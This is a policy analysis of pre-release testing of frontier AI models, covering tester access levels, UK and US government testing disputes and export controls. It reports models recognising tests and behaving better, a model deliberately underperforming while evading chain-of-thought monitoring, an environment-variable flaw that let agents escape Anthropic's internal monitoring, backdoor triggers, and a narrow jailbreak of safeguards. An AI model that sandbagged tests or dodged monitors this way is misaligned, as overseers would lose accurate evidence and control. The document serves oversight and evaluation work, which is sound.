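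A model can also spoil a test by recognising it and behaving more carefully than it would for a customer. Volkswagen's software did much the same, but its engineers designed it to, whereas a model may pick up the behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The tester will measure a rate of 2%. Secret questions don't prevent this, because a model can recognise that a question looks like a test even if it has never seen that question before. Misbehaviour in a recognised test is still informative, but good behaviour there is weak evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use can help, but before release the only such records come from inside the company.

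## Access to a model before its release

Outside testers rarely see a developer's records of how an unreleased model behaves in ordinary work. Most send requests to the model and read its answers for as many days as the developer allows. What they can find depends on how much more the developer lets them see and change.

### What access can include

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access as a combination of access to the model, information about it and time to use both.

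With the most basic access, which researchers call black-box access, testers can query the model and see its outputs but not its internal workings. The developer can make this far more useful by supplying snapshots from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, a way to switch off the filters, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Grey-box access lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. With white-box access, testers can also read and alter the model's activations (the values passing through the network as it runs) and retrain it for any goal they choose. A developer can offer much of this through a special interface, without letting the weights leave its servers.

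Information about a model helps testers interpret its behavior. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, a tester who has read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) has a better chance of telling whether the model lacked the necessary information or had been instructed not to answer. Developers can also share details of the training data, their own test results and the design of their safeguards, or let testers interview the staff who built them.

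Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels.

| | Access Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries to snapshots and helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the result), retraining towards any goal, direct access to the filters |
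| Training data | Subjects included and left out | Nothing further | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| How the model will run | System prompt, tools and permissions | Settings for tools and for generating answers | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
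| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 might suit a minor update, and Level 2 a model with a significant jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 3 for larger jumps when the decision to release depends on the results, as it does with a release gate. However, as of January 2026 they knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for developers, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably address the remaining risks. Companies had already offered fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling for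 earlier models.

### What testers can find at each level

Black-box access is often enough to show that a model is dangerous. If a helpful-only version writes a working attack, the tester doesn't need to know how the network produced it. Black-box access works less well for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). If the harmful act is a one-token answer, such as "yes" to an improper request, a tester with Level 2 access can read the 0.1% probability from a single query. Long answers are harder, because a model can word the same harmful content in a huge number of ways.

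Some faults are almost impossible to find from a model's outputs alone. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possibilities, too many for any tester to try. White-box access lets a tester search the network's internal workings for signs of the backdoor, and Charnock and colleagues say that even the full training data would not make up for lacking it in this case. But the evidence that white-box testing works better comes from models with public weights, so its value on the largest closed models is still uncertain.

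Fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability that a model has but doesn't show. If the model fails a task but performs it well after training on a few examples, too few to teach the skill, it probably had the ability already. This test matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, since they could bring out the same ability after release.

Testers with Level 1 access can look for hidden ability in the chain of thought, where a model may write that it is failing on purpose, but this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. The model broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, but when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, mostly by instructing it to, it could deliberately underperform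 in tests without detection. Measuring activations might help testers detect deliberate failure, but that takes Level 3 access.

Deeper access can also benefit developers. With more time and context, testers can rerun a doubtful test and avoid reporting a danger that isn't there.

### Agreements and days

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls the addition a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. Britain's AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, all "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

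Neither total measures how thorough the tests were, because a tester could count either an afternoon of queries or a month of fine-tuning as one evaluation. CAISI's total also includes models that were already on sale.

Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 before Anthropic released it in May 2025. Charnock and colleagues found in Anthropic's system cards that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, close to the 30-day window in US Executive Order 14409. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 while AISI was still testing the model's safeguards.

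In a week, a tester can run existing tests and try familiar jailbreaks. Charnock and colleagues say that even with three weeks, testers usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs. Processing speed also limits testing. The large test costed earlier needed about 165,000 tokens per second to finish in 14 days, and would need twice that to finish in seven.

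Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. With token probabilities, for instance, a tester can get a precise estimate from fewer attempts. More documents don't help in the same way, because a tester with five days may not have time to read them.

### Working inside the company

Even white-box access to a model doesn't show testers how its developer uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proposes giving independent testers the kind of access an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking and nuclear power.

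METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One involved an environment variable, which is a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on. Changing this variable made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model through an API would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

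Testers embedded at a developer can check which files and tools its agents can reach, whether the agents can get round limits on their access, and whether anybody reads the alerts when they do. They can also ask the engineers how a safeguard works and compare the answer with what they see. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote testers, but they would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

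Evaluators who work at a company's offices may still not have access to everything. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They could question staff about how the company had assembled its data, and they asked for a more complete set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

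The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues recommend that testers work continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unflattering. Serious problems would be reported to the company's board or a similar body, and to the government if the company failed to deal with them.

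An embedded tester might see a model months before customers do, which would remove much of the time pressure. But a quarterly report is too slow to influence many releases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so a tester who found a serious problem in the new model could have published it only after the launch. To affect the release, the tester would need to report urgent findings immediately to someone with the power to delay it. For now, the assessments also depend on promises that the companies could withdraw.

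### How Britain lost and regained access

AISI gained access to models by earning the companies' trust. Hiring experts from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped, according to CEPA, a think tank. AISI then reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

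The government had no legal power to delay or prohibit a model's release. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked how it could do so if AISI found that a model posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned a law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts and others that protect against chemical and biological incidents, but he named no power to stop the release itself. In another answer that day, also published by Parallel Parliament, he would not say which developers had given AISI their latest models, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parliament therefore had no regular way to notice if a developer stopped giving AISI its models.

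The Financial Times revealed that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

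Anthropic's reasons are still unclear. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That describes who could use the model, but a tester is not an ordinary customer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and security experts who use models to defend software. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to approved partners, and AISI had still tested that model. AISI's accident in July, when models it was testing acted against real targets, might have contributed, but Anthropic has not said so.

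AISI kept access to at least one American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model before its release in early September, with the filters against hacking turned off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited this test in a letter to a parliamentary committee as evidence that AISI's "trusted relationships" still worked.

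On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The American side said it wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That could be consistent with AISI's earlier tests if US agencies had tested each model first.

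The restriction did not last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Narayan confirmed in a speech that AISI would again test leading models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan attributed the reversal to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles, and the Telegraph said the minister had lobbied for the change.

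AISI's next major result appeared in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens, although AISI had expected the test to last for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI published the results about two weeks after the launch, but a government that learns of such an ability early can begin warning hospitals and companies before criminals have the model.

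The dispute showed that when access depends on goodwill, a developer or its government can end it without giving a reason. AISI had no contract or law that it could publicly enforce, so British ministers had to use diplomacy. Over the summer, AISI had published uncomfortable findings about Mythos 5. No public evidence links those findings to Anthropic's decision, but losing access without explanation adds to the pressure on testers to stay on good terms with developers.

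Testers may learn more from a company that cooperates voluntarily than from one forced to cooperate, which might share only what the law lists. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with design details and known vulnerabilities.

A British right of access would also have been of limited use in September. A law requiring AISI to test any frontier model before its sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. It would have applied to Claude Opus 5.5 if Anthropic wanted British customers on launch day. But if Washington had insisted on testing first, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments by selling the model in Britain later. A right of access is therefore more useful to a country whose customers the developers cannot do without, and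 Britain would have more bargaining power if it acted together with other countries.

### Theft, secrets and delay

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Their most serious concern is that someone will steal the weights, either through a tester's poorly protected computers or with a tester's help. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and identifies seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details and access that continues longer than it should. The work, which Google supported, also acknowledges the danger that developers will restrict access so much that testers can't do their job.

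Even a list of probabilities can give something away. A language model calculates its scores for all the possible next tokens, *z*, from a much shorter list of internal values, *h*:

*z = W·h*

where *W* is a fixed table of weights. If *h* has 8,000 entries, the lists of scores can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, even if each list has 100,000 scores. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete lists can therefore work out the length of *h*, which is a clue to the model's size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024. A limit on queries would be a poor defence, because an ordinary evaluation generates far more tokens than that. But the size of one internal layer is a small secret compared with the weights, and a developer could reasonably protect it with a contract.

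The usual technical way to protect the weights is to keep them on the developer's servers. Testers submit fine-tuning data or request particular activations through an interface, which returns the results. The developer can record every request, give each tester only the permissions the work requires, and set accounts to expire when the work ends. Some risk remains, since someone with enough white-box access may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from the results. The sealed chips described earlier could protect both sides better once they work well for large models.

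Testing on site avoids sending login details over the internet, where thieves might intercept them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that testers use the company's own computers, work away from unrelated projects and have any material checked before it leaves the site. The European Central Bank has similar rules for its inspectors, who work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting and can read that bank's systems but not change them.

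Trade secrets are harder to contain because people remember what they see. A tester who visits several laboratories could carry one company's methods to another without copying any files. Contracts can forbid disclosure and require testers to wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under a strict enough rule, testers could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

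Some developers will worry more about what testers might reveal. A tester may find that a monitoring system doesn't work as the company has publicly claimed, and a court could demand the tester's records, as a US federal court did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that invites testers takes on this risk while a more secretive rival avoids it. The developer can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and publish a reply. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. These clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to withdraw after a bad result, when the public most needs to know.

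The cost of delay depends on when testing starts. At the hypothetical cost of $5 million per day of delay used earlier, a four-week test would cost the developer $140 million if the finished model could not be released until the test ended. The developer can avoid most of that cost by giving testers snapshots during training, before the model is ready to launch. The testers would still need a few days with the final version, because the model may change a lot during those four weeks.

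## How the US government used testing and export powers in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the US government examine models with strong hacking abilities before release. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that had been on the market for three days. Testing under the order is voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to take part has to consider what other powers the government could use against it.

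### What the order asks of developers

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the testing. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body, but CAISI does not appear in the order.

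Under clause (a), the agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA Director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train on it, but they also can't work out for themselves whether their next model will be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the order wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

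Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

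The order's 30-day period ends on the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as ending at the public release, which may be weeks later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be using the framework. The order has no default rule for a review that runs late, and it doesn't require the developer to wait for the results or act on them.

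Clause (c) prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick could therefore use export law without breaching the order, and a developer could not have sued him under clause (c).

Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May. The draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gave the government up to 90 days, but it already contained the same clause against licensing, word for word. According to Lawfare, Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. His adviser David Sacks had reportedly warned him that reviews could slow American companies and that a voluntary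 system might one day become mandatory. University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a reposted news report, describes few substantive changes in the final text apart from the shorter window. The final order cut the window by 60 days but gave developers no new protection against the government's other powers.

### Eighteen days in June

The table gives the main events in the Anthropic case. The dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and its later post, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and a Reuters report, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The date of the lawsuit comes from Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

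| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter, which requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and disables both for all customers |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
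| 23 June | An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the letter |
| 26 June | A second letter lets selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but leaves Fable 5 restricted |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off American users. The company had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that restricting staff access could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

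### What each side said about the danger

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, but gave no details of the risk, according to the company.

Sacks gave a fuller account on X the next day, saying that a partner trusted by both sides had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An anonymous source gave another reason in Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which never had the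 safeguards that the jailbreak bypassed. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had also reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive. By its account, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, which came from Amazon researchers. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

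Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but they are specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check. A week after the letter, the government had given no official explanation, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had treated safeguards as inadequate that its own testers thought highly of.

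The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both sources were anonymous, and both could be right if one office approved the launch and another objected, or if the request for a pause came after 9 June, as Sacks's account suggests.

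### A recall after testing

Fable 5 had not failed a pre-release test. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

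The Amazon report is therefore compatible with the earlier results. The testers had shown that the safeguards were hard to defeat broadly, and Amazon's researchers then found a way round them for one kind of request. Before the launch, nobody had published a rule for responding to a narrow jailbreak. The government had no published standard for judging how serious one was, and Anthropic could not know in advance which findings could take its model off the market.

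A longer review before release might have caught this jailbreak technique, but it would not have settled how to handle later ones, because outsiders keep looking for jailbreaks as long as a model is on sale. Anthropic had not skipped the new review process, since the agencies had until 1 August to design it.

The eventual fix was much narrower than the recall. Anthropic trained a filter against the technique, which also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure because weaker models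 could do the same things, though Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher. A shared scale would help only if both sides accepted a third party's comparison of the models.

### The legal power and its limits

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence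 applications.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other was a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country.

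Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is one. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only the model's answers. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown found the opinions still on the bureau's website in June. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that, for something to count as an export, BIS has normally required the recipient to see the underlying technology, such as source code. Its rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

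Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Or it could treat certain answers as controlled technology themselves, such as the information needed to build a cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein thinks the rules arguably allow this second reading, but it would cover only the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use on that basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

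Commerce has an even weaker case for controlling a model offered only inside the United States. Nothing would cross the border, so it would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. If using a model counts as a release, the developer would need a licence for every user who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. If it doesn't, Commerce could restrict which employees handle the weights but would have no authority over ordinary customers.

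Even on the broader reading, a developer that checked its customers' status could keep selling the model to Americans, however dangerous it was. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Export law is also of little use against an American criminal, or against a model that causes harm in the United States without anyone asking it to. The power may also be weak against open-weight models, because the export rules exempt widely published software.

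### Acting fast and explaining later

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for the government acting quickly. If officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. An attack on a hospital or a power grid may be impossible to undo, whereas a company can usually win back its customers. On this argument, the officials needed good reason to worry about the jailbreak but did not have to be right about it.

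Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new frontier models, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

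The need for speed can justify acting before an investigation is complete, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding an explanation afterwards or leaving Fable 5 restricted for 18 days. The central question was whether other models on sale could do what Fable 5 had done, and Anthropic said on the first evening that they could. CAISI had the skills to test that claim quickly. If it was true, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep the ability from attackers, who could use another model.

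Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government relies on emergency controls and private pressure because it has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a security risk in a frontier model and no proportionate remedies. Both sides' arguments are compatible with a law that allowed an immediate suspension but made it expire unless officials produced their evidence within a few days.

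### Whether a developer can still refuse

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported. Approving a model is hard to reconcile with a system that has no licences. Transformer concluded in June that a developer now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

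In the inequality used earlier, this threat appears to raise *r*, the chance of a penalty for refusing a test, and *S*, the size of the penalty. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and it still suffered the recall. The inequality therefore needs another term, *k*, for the chance that a developer suffers the same penalty after cooperating. The developer cooperates when

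*d·c + q·L ≤ (r − k)·S + B*

In the earlier invented example, the review and the risk of a restriction cost the developer $120 million, and the other benefits of cooperation are worth $40 million. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if it also reduces the developer's expected loss from a recall by at least $80 million. If a recall would cost $1 billion, cooperation must lower the chance of one by at least eight percentage points. If cooperating doesn't make a recall less likely, the threat of one gives developers no reason to cooperate, however large the penalty.

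A recall can cost a company far more than the lost sales. At the earlier figure of $5 million a day, 18 days offline would mean only $90 million in lost sales. But customers who build products on a model may leave if it can be taken offline on a Friday evening, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public.

Other developers' behaviour depends on why they think the government singled out Anthropic. If Sacks is right that the company refused a request to fix a flaw, developers can protect themselves by responding to the government's concerns. If the reason was political, they gain more from friendly relations with the White House than from better tests. Anthropic was already disputing the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk, a decision Tom's Hardware dates to March and Just Security to February. Besides its limits on autonomous weapons, the company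 had wanted its contract to rule out domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the technology for "any lawful purpose". After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the letter, and Hegseth's remark does not prove that it did. But according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Rivals could reasonably conclude that test results were only part of the reason for the letter.

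OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the recall changed other developers' behaviour, although the company never said so. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the launch included about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6*. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

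Anthropic also became more cooperative, and the dispute over export law left the government with more of what it needs to test models. When the controls ended, the company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and significant computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic presented these commitments partly as a continuation of earlier work and did not describe them as a condition of getting its models back.

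The recall could also make the government's testers less well informed. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, yet Amazon's findings helped take Anthropic's main new product offline. A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model, or in a partner's, now has a reason to fix it quietly before telling the government. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but other developers may be less willing to if they can't predict how it will respond.

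Companies can still legally decline a government test, but doing so is risky for those with many foreign customers and engineers. A small developer that sells only to identified Americans can refuse much more safely, even if its model is no less dangerous.

### The framework since August

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions about the framework, including how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether it was truly voluntary. The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework,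 who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* has since reported that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. The government wants the tests because of what attackers could do, but these limits would exempt foreign models and any cheap model that could hack well.

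Semafor columnist Reed Albergotti defends some of the secrecy, seeing the reviews mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Albergotti also doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. Protecting that head start is a good reason to classify the benchmark and its results, but not to hide the procedure, including how long a review can last, who decides, and what happens if the government and the developer disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

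The secrecy also makes the framework hard to evaluate. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not check later releases against its rules. GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a release that the government delayed and altered, but it came before the framework. The White House temporarily asked developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them, which suggests that officials expected to go first even when testing was supposedly voluntary.

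On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord on safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor but report its progress to the government, which has already shown that it can take a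 model off the market in an evening.

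## Laws and bills that make release depend on testing

In December 2026, a company with a new model could not look up how long the US government might take to examine it, or what would happen if the examiners ran late. A statute could set public rules for both. The laws and bills on pre-release testing differ mainly in who tests the model, how long the tester has, what happens if the tester misses the deadline, who may block the release, and what that authority must find before blocking it.

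The table compares the laws in force in the EU and China, two bills before the US Congress, and proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for American lawmakers.

| Design and status | Who tests | Time allowed | If the tester is late | Who may block | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
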